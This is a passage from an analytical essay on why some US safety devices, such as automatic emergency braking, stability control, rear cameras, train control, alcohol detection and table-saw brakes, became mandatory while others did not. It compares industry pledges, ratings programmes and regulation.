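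In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Massie's amendment to remove the law's funding. Two Republicans then offered amendments to repeal the requirement altogether, Roy in April (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026) and Burlison in May (2026). On 3 June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment by two Republicans and a Democrat, according to Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. It would block money for the rule but states that the transportation secretary "may study" the technology. The next day the committee approved the whole spending bill by 34 to 27 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). The bill still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate.

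By July, rumours that the government would be able to shut off 2027 models had spread so widely that corrections were published by Consumer Reports (2026) and the car site Jalopnik (Hughes, 2026, *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*). The device doesn't become compulsory until NHTSA issues a final rule, and by late October, according to Fix, it hadn't proposed one. Supporters expect no decision before 2027, and carmakers would then have two or three years to install the device, so the first cars required to have it would appear in about 2029 at the earliest.

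The public anger over the 1974 interlock came from people who had used it, whereas passive alcohol detection has not yet wrongly stopped anyone in a car they bought. Opponents are reacting to what they imagine the device will do, and NHTSA's delay has given them five years to do so. But in a Johns Hopkins survey that IIHS cited, 65 percent of people agreed that all new cars should have a sensor to stop drivers over the limit. Bradbury doubted that they would have agreed if the question had described cameras monitoring their faces.

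### Whether protected drivers take more risks

A device that works as designed may still save fewer lives than engineers expect. Sam Peltzman gave the best-known reason in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. If belts and padded dashboards make a crash less likely to kill them, they drive faster. People in cars then gain less safety than the engineers predicted, and pedestrians are worse off because they face faster cars with no new protection. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

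To test the idea, Peltzman built a statistical model of US road deaths from 1947 to 1965, before federal safety standards, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers. He used it to estimate how many people would have died without the standards in the years after they began, and the actual total was about the same. Fewer car occupants seemed to die than predicted, but more pedestrians did, and Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour had completely cancelled the benefit of the standards.

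Few researchers now accept that conclusion. In a 1984 reanalysis, John Graham and Steven Garber found that the result depended on the mathematical form of the model. With another reasonable form, the standards had saved thousands of lives a year. The same year, Robert Crandall and Graham found signs of extra danger to pedestrians and cyclists, but much smaller than the gain to people in cars. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt use across US states and found that belts saved lives, though fewer than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers put other people at more risk.

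Risk compensation does seem to occur with some devices. In a German study in the 1980s and early 1990s, a Munich taxi company fitted antilock brakes to part of its fleet. Those cabs had about as many accidents as the others, and observers riding as ordinary passengers noted that their drivers took corners harder. Drivers can feel what antilock brakes let them do, but they get no such feedback from an air bag, which may be why compensation is hard to find for devices that only matter in a crash.

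Alcohol detection could cause a similar problem. Carmakers warned that some people would treat a car that starts as permission to drive, and NHTSA asked the public about the same danger. A person at 0.07 who would once have called a taxi might now drive if the car starts. These drivers are already a danger, since IIHS estimated that also stopping those between 0.05 and 0.08 would save another 1,239 lives a year. Nobody knows how many more people would drive in that range if cars had alcohol detection.

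### A working device that failed the cost test

The agency doubted the value of side underride guards rather than their reliability. When a car hits the side of a truck trailer, it can slide underneath, and the trailer may strike the windshield before the car's crumple zones and air bags can offer much protection. A guard along the side of the trailer stops the car. It has no sensor that could give a false alarm, and IIHS has shown in crash tests that it works.

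In April 2023 NHTSA estimated that requiring the guards on new trailers would prevent about 17 deaths and 69 serious injuries a year, at a cost of $970 million to $1.2 billion. After converting injuries into equivalent deaths and discounting future benefits, the agency put the cost at $74 million to $104 million per life saved. That was at least six times the roughly $12 million it then used as the value of preventing a death.

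IIHS thought the guards could prevent 159 to 217 deaths a year, around ten times NHTSA's estimate. Dividing NHTSA's cost by the IIHS figures gives very roughly $4 million to $8 million per life saved, which would pass a cost-benefit test. The two bodies largely agreed about the physics but disagreed about how many people die in crashes that a guard would make survivable. That number is hard to learn because police reports often don't record whether a car went under the trailer. A high cost per life saved is therefore a good reason to refuse a mandate only if someone has counted the deaths carefully.

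### Telling an unready device from an excuse

Companies have often said that a technology wasn't ready shortly before they had to produce it. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 percent within about five years. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, warned that the law could stop car production. Most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which made much of the reduction possible. But the industry had a point about the timing. Congress and regulators postponed the final limits several times, and carmakers met those for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide around 1981, about six years late.

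Regulators also sometimes require a technology before it is ready. NHTSA in effect required antilock brakes on heavy trucks from 1975, and the systems failed on the road often enough that a federal court suspended the requirement in 1978. The truckers who had called them unready were right. NHTSA required antilock brakes again in 1995, by which time they worked.

IIHS relies on examples of the first kind. It argued that NHTSA should use its power to force the development of technology, and that a requirement would lead to alcohol sensors being finished. It also disputed that NHTSA must perfect a test first. For electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, the agency had set some requirements without a test for them and had manufacturers keep supporting documents.

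A claim that a device is unready should come with measurements, ideally from someone with no stake in the answer. Such measurements are largely missing for alcohol detection. NHTSA wrote that nobody had independently verified accuracy near 99.9 percent, but it didn't publish the error rates that current sensors achieve. The state test fleets should be able to supply some. The rates matter because a sensor that wrongly stops one sober driver in 500 is clearly unfit to require, while one that wrongly stops one in 50,000 may not be.

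It also helps to ask what would change an objector's mind, because an objector who names a standard can later be held to it. The carmakers urged NHTSA to study how many errors the public would tolerate, but proposed no figure in that discussion. NHTSA said it hadn't decided on one, and Bradbury wanted the agency to aim for 100 percent, which no device can reach. Without an achievable target, engineers can improve the sensors for years and still be unable to show that they are good enough.

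The same regulator sometimes treats a technology as ready for one use and unready for another. When NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic braking rule, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety pointed out, in a statement quoted by Perez, that the Transportation Department was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking. This suggests that the technology was ready for ordinary cars but doesn't prove it, because many self-driving cars use laser sensors that would be expensive to add to ordinary cars.

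By these tests, passive alcohol detection wasn't ready in 2026. NHTSA and the carmakers had found no product to install, and IIHS, which wants the mandate, agreed that the technology wasn't readily available. But that can't explain the attempts to repeal the law, because the law already allows for delay. Members of Congress who objected only to the sensors' accuracy could have waited for better ones, or supported the bill that would pay $45 million to whoever first produces a consumer-ready device. Those who voted to repeal or defund the requirement would still oppose it if the sensors were perfect, or at least haven't said what accuracy would satisfy them.

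## The view that voluntary adoption can take the place of a mandate

While Congress fought over alcohol detection, carmakers put automatic emergency braking in nearly every new car in the United States, before any law required it. People who prefer voluntary adoption to mandates think safety devices normally spread this way. In their view, buyers want safe cars, insurers want fewer claims and each carmaker wants better safety scores than its rivals, so a device that works will reach most new cars once shoppers can tell which models have it. An agency that then writes a rule is mostly requiring what carmakers already do.

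Supporters of voluntary adoption also argue that a rule can keep a design from changing. US headlight standards assumed that every car had a high beam and a low beam. That kept out adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver, until NHTSA changed the standard in 2022. Europeans had been able to buy them for years.

### The pledge of 2016

In September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS publicly challenged carmakers to make automatic braking standard. Twenty companies that together had more than 99 percent of the US market later agreed to fit it to virtually all their light vehicles by September 2022, and to heavier pickups and vans by September 2025 (IIHS 2016). They also agreed to report their progress publicly every year, and the systems had to reach a set level in a track test. Many of the AI companies' voluntary commitments have no such test, which makes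 them much harder to check.

NHTSA expected the pledge to make the device standard three years sooner than a rule could, because it thought no rule could take effect before 2025. Consumer groups had petitioned for a rule that January. NHTSA denied the petition a year later, saying it was already encouraging the technology in ways that left room for innovation.

The annual reports collected in IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) show that companies adopted automatic emergency braking at different rates. The table gives the share of light vehicles with the system at five of the companies, for production years ending in August.

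| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 92% | 97% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Ford | 65% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| General Motors | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Porsche | 38% | 55% | 70% | 96% |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 10% | 14% | 96% | 96% |

All 20 automakers had reached at least 95 percent autobrake adoption by August 2023. Competition may be enough to explain why Toyota was nearly finished three years early, but it explains Stellantis's progress less well. Stellantis was still at 43 percent in 2021, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022), and more than doubled that figure in the last year before the deadline. Its customers presumably changed little in those twelve months, so the deadline and the published rankings probably contributed.

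The pledge also set no separate target for vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, which are among the most dangerous to other people on the road. A company could therefore average them in with its cars. General Motors already met the final goal in 2023, even though only 6 percent of its vehicles in that weight class had the system.

The pledge clearly put basic systems in cars years before any rule did, but that comparison overstates its advantage. NHTSA had put off writing a rule partly because companies were fitting the device voluntarily, and started one only after Congress ordered it in 2021. If the agency had begun in 2016 and kept to its own estimated schedule, a binding standard might have applied from about 2025 instead of 2029 or later.

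### What the voluntary systems achieved

The best crash figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its analysts matched records of 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. They compared how often cars with and without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead, and used crashes that the system couldn't affect to adjust for differences in how much the two groups were driven.

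Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes, and 55 percent fewer that caused moderate or worse injuries, according to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). In an earlier analysis of the same vehicles, the reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). The analysts couldn't tell whether drivers had switched the system off, so it may do somewhat better when left on.

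The result was much weaker for pedestrians and cyclists. Cars with pedestrian braking hit them 8.5 percent less often, and there were too few deaths and serious injuries for the analysts to be confident that the braking affected those.

The market argument itself would lead one to expect this difference, since the buyer pays for pedestrian detection and somebody else benefits.

### How ratings press on carmakers

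A rating programme tests cars, publishes the scores and lets carmakers advertise the good ones. Carmakers don't have to compete for good scores, and a car with a bad score is still legal to sell. But a carmaker has a reason to catch up when a rival has the top award, and the raters can make the test harder without a public comment period or a lawsuit.

Europe's programme, Euro NCAP, began publishing results in 1997. Carmakers complained that its criteria were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo earned four stars within months. Euro NCAP started giving points for seat-belt reminders in the early 2000s, long before European law required them.

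In the United States, IIHS gives the most closely watched awards. The insurers that fund it save money when people crash less. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and made a night-time version a condition of its highest award in 2023. In 2024 it replaced its old braking test with a higher-speed test that also uses motorcycle and truck targets. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* describes a similar approach, in which the magazine adds points for standard automatic braking with pedestrian detection and limits its Top Picks to cars whose systems work at highway speeds.

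Voluntary adoption can bring quick improvement. In an IIHS test at 43.5 mph, 10 percent of the 2023 models tested avoided a stationary target car on every run, compared with 56 percent of the 2024 models. Some of that increase may reflect the federal rule that NHTSA proposed in May 2023, and some may reflect engineering work that began earlier.

Government rating programmes can also be slow. In December 2015 NHTSA planned to rate automatic braking in its five-star programme, starting with 2018 models. It began listing the feature as recommended, but the first vehicle to pass its four updated driver-assistance tests was a 2026 Tesla Model Y, CollisionWeek reported.

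Safety raters have mostly rewarded devices that drivers don't mind. IIHS, which aims to cut US road deaths by 30 percent by 2030, plans by then to give credit for features that discourage risky driving. These features will be a harder test of whether ratings can spread safety technology, because a shopper who would hate a car that resists speeding may take a high score as a reason not to buy it. The likely compromise is a feature the driver can turn off, but then a car could earn the points even if its owner never uses the feature. Drivers can already turn off the speed warnings in new European cars.

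### Seat-belt reminders in front and in back

Carmakers adopted stronger front seat-belt reminders before US law required them. The law still required only a brief chime for the driver, a standard from the 1970s, yet almost every 2022 model also had a warning for the front passenger, and in the vast majority of cars the front warnings lasted at least 90 seconds. NHTSA took this as evidence that buyers accept reminders far longer than the legal minimum. For the front seats, the 2025 rule mostly requires what carmakers were already doing.

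The figure for rear seats was about 47 percent. Drivers hear the front chime themselves, often on the test drive, but they seldom sit in the back, where the passengers are often children or other people who didn't choose the car. American raters also started late, since IIHS didn't begin scoring reminders until 2022.

Buyers would have gained from a rear seat belt warning, but half the market didn't supply one voluntarily. NHTSA estimates that the warning costs roughly $4 million to $6 million per life saved, even before counting the injuries it prevents. That is well under the $14.1 million the agency now uses as the value of preventing a death. A defender of voluntary adoption could answer that carmakers were perhaps sensible to spend on the front seats, where about 8,400 people die unbelted each year, compared with about 820 in the back. But people in the back also buckle up less, 82 percent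 of them in 2022 against 92 percent in front. The 2025 rule gave carmakers until September 2027 to add the rear warning, and NHTSA has since moved that deadline to September 2028.

### The pledge and the rule compared

The braking mandate requires something very different from what carmakers promised. This weakens its opponents' argument that carmakers made a law unnecessary by keeping their promise.

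| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid any contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Avoid any contact, in daylight and in the dark |
| Speeds at which the brakes must act | Only the test speeds | Up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Braking for no reason | Not covered | Two tests |
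| Faults | Not covered | The car must detect them and tell the driver |
| Enforcement | Public reports | Recalls and fines |

A car could meet the pledge and still hit a stopped vehicle at 15 mph after approaching it at 25. The rule requires cars to stop in tests at up to 62 mph, which means shedding nearly ten times as much energy.

Most new cars do far better than the pledge requires, so the rule would add less than the table suggests. NHTSA estimated that it would prevent 362 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year. About two-thirds of those deaths are of pedestrians, the people the voluntary systems have protected least. NHTSA put the cost at around $350 million a year, or about $1 million per life saved, without counting the injuries prevented. Carmakers replied that this estimate left out some of their costs.

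Those benefits will shrink if ratings keep making cars perform more alike, as the benefits of the front-seat reminder rule did while NHTSA was writing it. But ratings improve the models that compete for awards, and a mandate matters most for the cars that score badly. Consumer Reports still found uneven performance, particularly at higher speeds and for pedestrians at night.

The braking rule avoids most of the danger of freezing a design, because it sets a result and lets the manufacturer choose the sensors, the timing and the force of the braking. The pledge froze more, because its standard came from a test that IIHS has since replaced, and ten years later a system that slows a car by 10 mph still satisfies it.

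### Whether the rule is out of reach

The carmakers' better argument is that no company can reliably meet the rule. In its June 2024 petition against the rule, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that only one of the 2023 models NHTSA tested avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. It added that these cars were designed only to meet the pledge. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but in making it the Alliance also concedes that manufacturers had built to the level they agreed to, and that the tests couldn't show what manufacturers were capable of.

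NHTSA (2024) answered in November that the technology needn't be expensive, since the successful car cost less than the average new car. It also cited the jump from 10 to 56 percent in the IIHS test. It said the Safety Act allowed it to force technology forward, and that no single car had to meet every requirement already. The IIHS figure is weaker support than it looks, because that test stopped at 43.5 mph and a car needs almost twice the distance to stop from 62 mph.

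The two sides also disagreed about repeated runs. Carmakers wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven, while NHTSA insisted on success every time. A car that avoids the target on 95 percent of runs would pass a five-out-of-seven test more than 99 percent of the time, but would have only about a 60 percent chance of passing ten different tests with one run each. Manufacturers would therefore have to build in a large margin to meet NHTSA's standard, but on the road a car has only one chance to avoid a stopped truck.

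High speeds also make false alarms harder to avoid. On a dry road, a car doing 62 mph needs about 45 metres to stop under hard braking, so the system must brake at least a second and a half before the car would hit something. At 25 mph, a little over half a second is enough. During the extra second, an attentive driver may be about to change lanes, and braking then could cause a rear-end crash. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, predicted endless frustration for drivers. They could do little about it, because the rule forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off. If Bozzella is right, the rule could provoke a backlash like the one against the 1974 seat-belt interlock.

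NHTSA rejected most of the petitions, and the Alliance sued on 17 January 2025. In its suit, it called the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*). Three days later a new president took office and froze pending regulations. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). By July the Transportation Department was listing its planned changes to the rule as "deregulatory" (Sidley, *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, 2026).

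In November 2026 NHTSA proposed its two-year extension, to September 2031. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, found it remarkable that so large an industry couldn't comply in the three years that remained, when 90 percent of new cars had some form of the system. But that share is little evidence of whether those cars could pass the harder test. 2025 models had trouble in NHTSA's tests, which suggests that carmakers were partly right about the timing but doesn't show that the standard is impossible to meet. Publishing how many models fail, at which speeds and how often, would help settle the question.

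The proposal leaves the main performance requirements in place for now. But NHTSA has asked for comments on whether the rule is practicable and how often cars brake for no reason, so it could still weaken those requirements. If no car met the standard early, the two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths. The real number will be lower, and it depends largely on how far the raters push carmakers in the meantime.

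## Which explanation fits: devices that were required compared with devices that were not

Most of the devices described so far ran into trouble, and each of those cases had an apparent cause, such as a carmaker's lobbying, public anger or a slow agency. But studying only the cases that went badly can't show why they did. A doctor who interviewed only heart patients would find that most of them ate breakfast. That wouldn't show that breakfast causes heart attacks, because most healthy people eat it too. Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome and so having nothing to compare them with.

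Carmakers objected to air bags and to the automatic braking rule. If they objected just as hard to devices that became compulsory within a few years, their objections explain very little. A fair test therefore needs to include devices that governments did require, at least one of them quickly. A case from outside transport also helps, because it involves different companies and a different agency.

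### Electronic stability control, 2004 to 2011

Electronic stability control helps a driver whose car is starting to skid. It uses sensors to compare where the driver is steering with how fast the car is turning. If the rear slides outwards in a left-hand bend, the system briefly brakes the right front wheel to swing the car back into line, and cuts engine power if necessary.

American buyers could get electronic stability control on some Mercedes-Benz and BMW models from 1997. In 2004 NHTSA compared crashes of cars that had it with crashes of earlier versions of the same models. To allow for the number of cars on the road, it measured single-vehicle crashes against collisions between vehicles, which it assumed the system didn't affect. Cars with stability control had about 50 single-vehicle crashes for every thousand collisions with other vehicles, and the earlier cars had about 76, so the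 system seemed to prevent 35 percent of single-vehicle crashes. A larger study soon afterwards found 71 percent fewer single-vehicle rollovers in cars with the system and 84 percent fewer in sport utility vehicles. Rollovers were then killing more than 10,000 Americans a year.

In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule to reduce rollovers by April 2009. The agency proposed one in September 2006 and finished it seven months later, two years early. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), NHTSA estimated that electronic stability control would cost $111 a car, or $479 for a car that also needed antilock brakes, and would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It put the cost per life saved between $180,000 and $450,000, far below any value the government has recently put on preventing a death.

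Nearly everyone who commented was in favour. Carmakers argued about the tests and the timetable, and the only outright objections came from a few individuals, some of whom feared that the system would take control from the driver at a critical moment. NHTSA had proposed that 30 percent of each company's vehicles comply in the first year, but it then raised this to 55 percent after studying manufacturers' production plans. All new cars had to comply from September 2011.

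The rule could easily have stalled over the need for an objective test. NHTSA had no repeatable test for one of the two kinds of skid, in which the car keeps going straight when the driver steers, and expected that developing one would take several years. It required the equipment that deals with such skids anyway, and let its staff check the manufacturer's documents instead of running a test.

This case counts against the idea that rulemaking procedure is slow in itself. The agency followed the same steps and faced the same courts as in its other rules. It finished this rule in 2007, the same year it received the petition for rear-seat belt reminders, but it didn't finish the reminder rule until 2025.

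### Rear-view cameras, 2008 to 2018

The law that ordered the camera rule is named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father accidentally reversed over him. It is dated 2007 but took effect in early 2008. Cameron's father was among those who sued when NHTSA missed the law's deadline, according to *Rear Visibility Standard*, a page on the campaign group KidsAndCars.org's site.

Testing cheaper devices accounted for part of the delay. Drivers whose cars only beeped at obstacles mostly ignored the beep, or paused briefly and kept reversing. The view in mirrors was too small and distorted. Cameras prevented 28 to 33 percent of the crashes, so NHTSA chose them.

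NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) put the cost of a rearview camera at $43 to $45 for a car that already had a screen and $132 to $142 for one that didn't. Reversing vehicles under 10,000 pounds killed about 210 people a year, nearly a third of them children under five. Cameras in every vehicle would save 58 to 69 lives a year, but carmakers were on course to fit them to 73 percent of new vehicles by 2018 anyway, so the rule itself would save only 13 to 15. The rule would cost at least $546 million a year and bring benefits worth at most $396 million.

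NHTSA argued that this calculation left out the suffering of the drivers, who in these crashes are often the victim's own parents or carers. The agency thought that this suffering couldn't easily be turned into dollars. The requirement took full effect on 1 May 2018.

### Positive train control, 1969 to 2020

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the engineer passes a red signal or goes too fast. A computer on the locomotive receives the train's position, speed limits and signal states by radio and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't.

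The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has called for positive train control since two passenger trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. The NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents it had investigated, starting with Darien, that train control would have prevented. They killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to the Belfer Center's *Positive Train Control*, a Harvard case study. The railroad Burlington Northern successfully tested a system on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1993 but never extended it, because it was expensive and the technology was still immature (GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a review by Congress's audit office).

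On 12 September 2008, a commuter train engineer in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles was texting and missed a red signal. The train hit a freight train head-on and 25 people died. Thirty-four days later, President Bush signed a law requiring train control.

The law failed the usual cost-benefit test by a wide margin. *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (GAO, 2010) reports that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, expected costs of $13.2 billion over 20 years and safety benefits of $674 million, a ratio of about 20 to 1. FRA (2010) described the law as a decision to go ahead "despite the implementation costs." GAO distrusted the exact figures, some of which rested on ten-year-old data, but agreed that costs exceeded benefits. The estimate left out savings on fuel and scheduling, which nobody could predict.

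Congress set a deadline of December 2015. Railroads had to develop more than 20 major components. By the end of 2012, they had spent $2.8 billion and fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives. Congress moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed further extensions for railroads that needed them. On 29 December 2020, two days before the last date allowed, the agency announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of route that needed it (FRA's *Federal Railroad Administration Announces Landmark Achievement* (2020)).

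### The table-saw brake, 2003 to 2025

SawStop's brake works because skin conducts electricity and dry wood barely does. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade, and when a finger changes the signal, a block of aluminium springs into the teeth and stops the blade. The user gets a nick instead of losing a finger, but then has to buy a new brake cartridge and usually a new blade. Wet wood can also trigger the brake.

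Table saws injure an estimated 54,850 Americans a year and cause 4,000 amputations, at a cost of over $4 billion, according to a consumer group quoted in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. Very few of the victims die, so cost per life saved and rankings of safety problems by deaths are the wrong measures here.

SawStop petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 2003. The commission published an advance notice in October 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023 (CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023)). Objectors included the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses. It complained in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the commission hadn't properly estimated what small manufacturers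 would pay, including for licences.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, called for an end to the proposal because it would favour one company's patents. The CPSC withdrew it on 29 September. The withdrawal notice, CPSC (2025), states that the commission doesn't intend to issue a final rule and would have to start again with a new proposal if it decided to pursue one. The CPSC later listed the withdrawal among its achievements, saying it had "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly."

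The fear of a monopoly had some basis. Bosch sold a rival saw in the United States until 2017, when SawStop won a patent case that blocked imports of the Bosch saw. But by 2025 some of SawStop's patents had expired, and the company had offered to share a key patent still in force. Altendorf and Felder were selling saws that detect a hand by other means, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. Those are large workshop machines, though. The cheap saws that many amateurs buy still had no obvious alternative to SawStop's design.

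### Twelve devices side by side

The last column of the table shows the time from the first good evidence that the device worked, whether from crashes, trials or realistic tests, to the law or final rule. Several of the starting dates are a matter of judgement and could shift by a few years.

| Device | Who pays | Does the user notice it? | Whom it mainly protects | Disaster or named victims | Who stood to profit | From proof to requirement |
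|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | Car buyers | Rarely | People in the car | Only indirectly | Several parts makers | 3 years (2004–2007) |
| Rear-view camera | Car buyers | Yes, as a help | Pedestrians, often the driver's family | Cameron Gulbransen | Several parts makers | About 4 years (2010–2014) |
| Automatic braking | Car buyers | Rarely | People in cars, pedestrians | None | Several parts makers | About 8 years (2016–2024) |
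| Air bag | Car buyers | Only in a crash | People in the car | None | Parts makers, insurers | About 8 years (1976–1984) |
| Positive train control | Railroads | Yes, but the user is an employee | Passengers, crews, people near the track | Chatsworth crash | Signalling companies | 15 years (1993–2008) |
| Long seat-belt reminder | Car buyers | Only if unbelted | The unbelted person | None | Nobody much | 21 years (2004–2025) |
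| Seat-belt interlock | Car buyers | On every trip | People in the front seats | None | Carmakers hoping to avoid air bags | Required in 1972 before proof, banned in 1974 |
| Speed governor (cars) | Car owners | Constantly | Pedestrians | Child deaths in general | Nobody much | Never required |
| Truck speed limiter | Trucking companies | Constantly | People in other vehicles | Cullum Owings | Large trucking companies | Effect on crashes unproven; dropped in 2025 |
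| Passive alcohol detection | Car buyers | When it stops the car | Drunk drivers and people they hit | The Abbas family | Sensor makers | Unproven; ordered in 2021, no rule yet |
| Side underride guard | Trailer buyers | No | People in cars that hit trailers | Several bereaved families | A few guard makers | Not required 9 years after crash tests |
| Table-saw brake | Saw buyers | Only when it fires | The user | None | SawStop | Not required 22 years after first sales |

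Half of the twelve devices are required now or will be on a fixed date. A sample this small can disprove a claim that something always or never happens, but it can't measure how much each factor matters. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. The twelve are also well-known disputes, so they underrepresent devices that an agency required without a fight or that a company quietly dropped before anyone proposed requiring them.

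### Producers or users as the decisive opponents

Four of the twelve devices can restrict ordinary people who are doing nothing dangerous: the speed governor, the seat-belt interlock, the truck speed limiter and alcohol detection. None of these is in force for the general public, while six of the other eight devices are compulsory. If the six compulsory devices had been chosen at random from the twelve, all four restrictive ones would have been left out only about 3 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who searches a dozen cases for a pattern will often find one that fits about as well.

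Producers opposed devices that were eventually required as well as devices that were not. Carmakers fought air bags for over a decade and sued over automatic braking, and both rules still exist. Such opposition seems to affect how long a rule takes and how strict it is more than whether it is adopted. The exceptions are the table-saw brake and the side underride guard, which don't restrain anyone and still aren't required. Opponents of both had a respectable argument, about patents for the saw and about cost for the guard.

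Train control is the most useful case for testing the view that users refuse restraint. It restrains a train roughly as Cincinnati's speed governor would have restrained a car, and it acts whenever the engineer breaks a limit. But the engineers it restrains are employees who already had to obey the same limits, while the passengers who benefit are voters and never touch the controls. Truck drivers are employees too, but many own their trucks and lose income when a limiter slows them down. So resistance probably depends less on how strict a device is than on whether the people it restrains also pay for it, vote on it or buy it.

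A defender of the producer view could reasonably reply that companies win most completely when nobody proposes the rule, and the table omits those cases. NHTSA publishes its reasons when it denies a petition for a new standard, so a researcher could list every petition since the 1960s and record who opposed it, how much the device would have restrained drivers, and the outcome. If inspectors in Europe counted how many drivers switch off their speed warnings, researchers could test the user view by comparing countries with and without an organised campaign against the warnings. The comparison would show whether drivers dislike the warnings even without industry encouragement.

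### Whether the device had proved itself

Regulators required the interlock in cars and antilock brakes on heavy trucks before either worked well, and had to give up both requirements within a few years. A court suspended the antilock requirement in 1978. But a mandate for an unproven device can survive. Congress ordered train control when much of it existed only on paper, and that mandate survived because Congress postponed the deadline instead of repealing the law. Railroads were also a few dozen large organisations that a regulator could supervise one by one, whereas the interlock went straight to millions of car owners.

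Good evidence that a device works doesn't guarantee that it will be required either. Researchers had good evidence for long-lasting seat-belt reminders two decades before they were required, and the table-saw brake has worked reliably enough to sell since 2004 but is still not required.

How much safety a device buys for the money ought to matter more. Stability control fits that idea, since it was the cheapest way to save a life and the fastest to become law. The other devices fit it badly. Automatic braking costs about $1 million per life saved and rear-seat reminders $4 million to $6 million, yet both took much longer than stability control. Cameras cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million per life saved and became law anyway.

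The sharpest comparison is between train control, which the government requires, and side underride guards, which it doesn't. The accidents on the safety board's list killed about six people a year. At that rate, about 120 people would die over the 20 years that the $13.2 billion cost estimate covers, so train control costs roughly $110 million per death prevented. This figure is crude because it ignores injuries and property damage, but it is close to the $74 million to $104 million that NHTSA calculated for the guards.

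These figures come from different years and methods, and IIHS thinks NHTSA's figure for the guards is about ten times too high. Checking the forecasts for old rules against what happened would give better evidence. If agencies have regularly overestimated costs, some of the devices they rejected as too expensive were probably worth requiring.

### Disasters and named victims

The obvious difference between the trains and the trailers is the Chatsworth crash, which killed 25 people at once in a large city and had a single clear cause. Underride crashes kill people one or two at a time on ordinary roads. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people will send money to save a sick child they have read about, but won't notice that a failing hospital budget will let several unnamed patients die. A law named after a two-year-old gains support for the same reason.

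Stability control, air bags, automatic braking and seat-belt reminders all became compulsory without a disaster of their own, so a disaster isn't necessary for a mandate. Stability control is the least certain example, because the Firestone tyre scandal of 2000 involved many rollover deaths and had already put pressure on Congress and NHTSA.

Disasters aren't enough to get a device required either. Cullum Owings, a student, died in 2002 when a speeding truck hit his car, and the group his parents founded joined the 2006 petition for truck speed limiters. The agencies dropped the rule 19 years after the petition. Parents of people killed in underride crashes have campaigned for side guards for years. The deaths of the Abbas family led to the alcohol detection law within three years, but regulators have yet to issue a rule under it.

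Accounts of disasters usually leave out the ones that changed nothing, but the safety board's list of train accidents includes them. Of the 154 accidents on the list, one led to a national requirement. Eleven people died near Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1996, and nine died in Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, where 554 more went to hospital, but neither crash was enough to bring one about. By 2008 more people had died, and several railroads had also tested working systems, so Congress had something definite to require.

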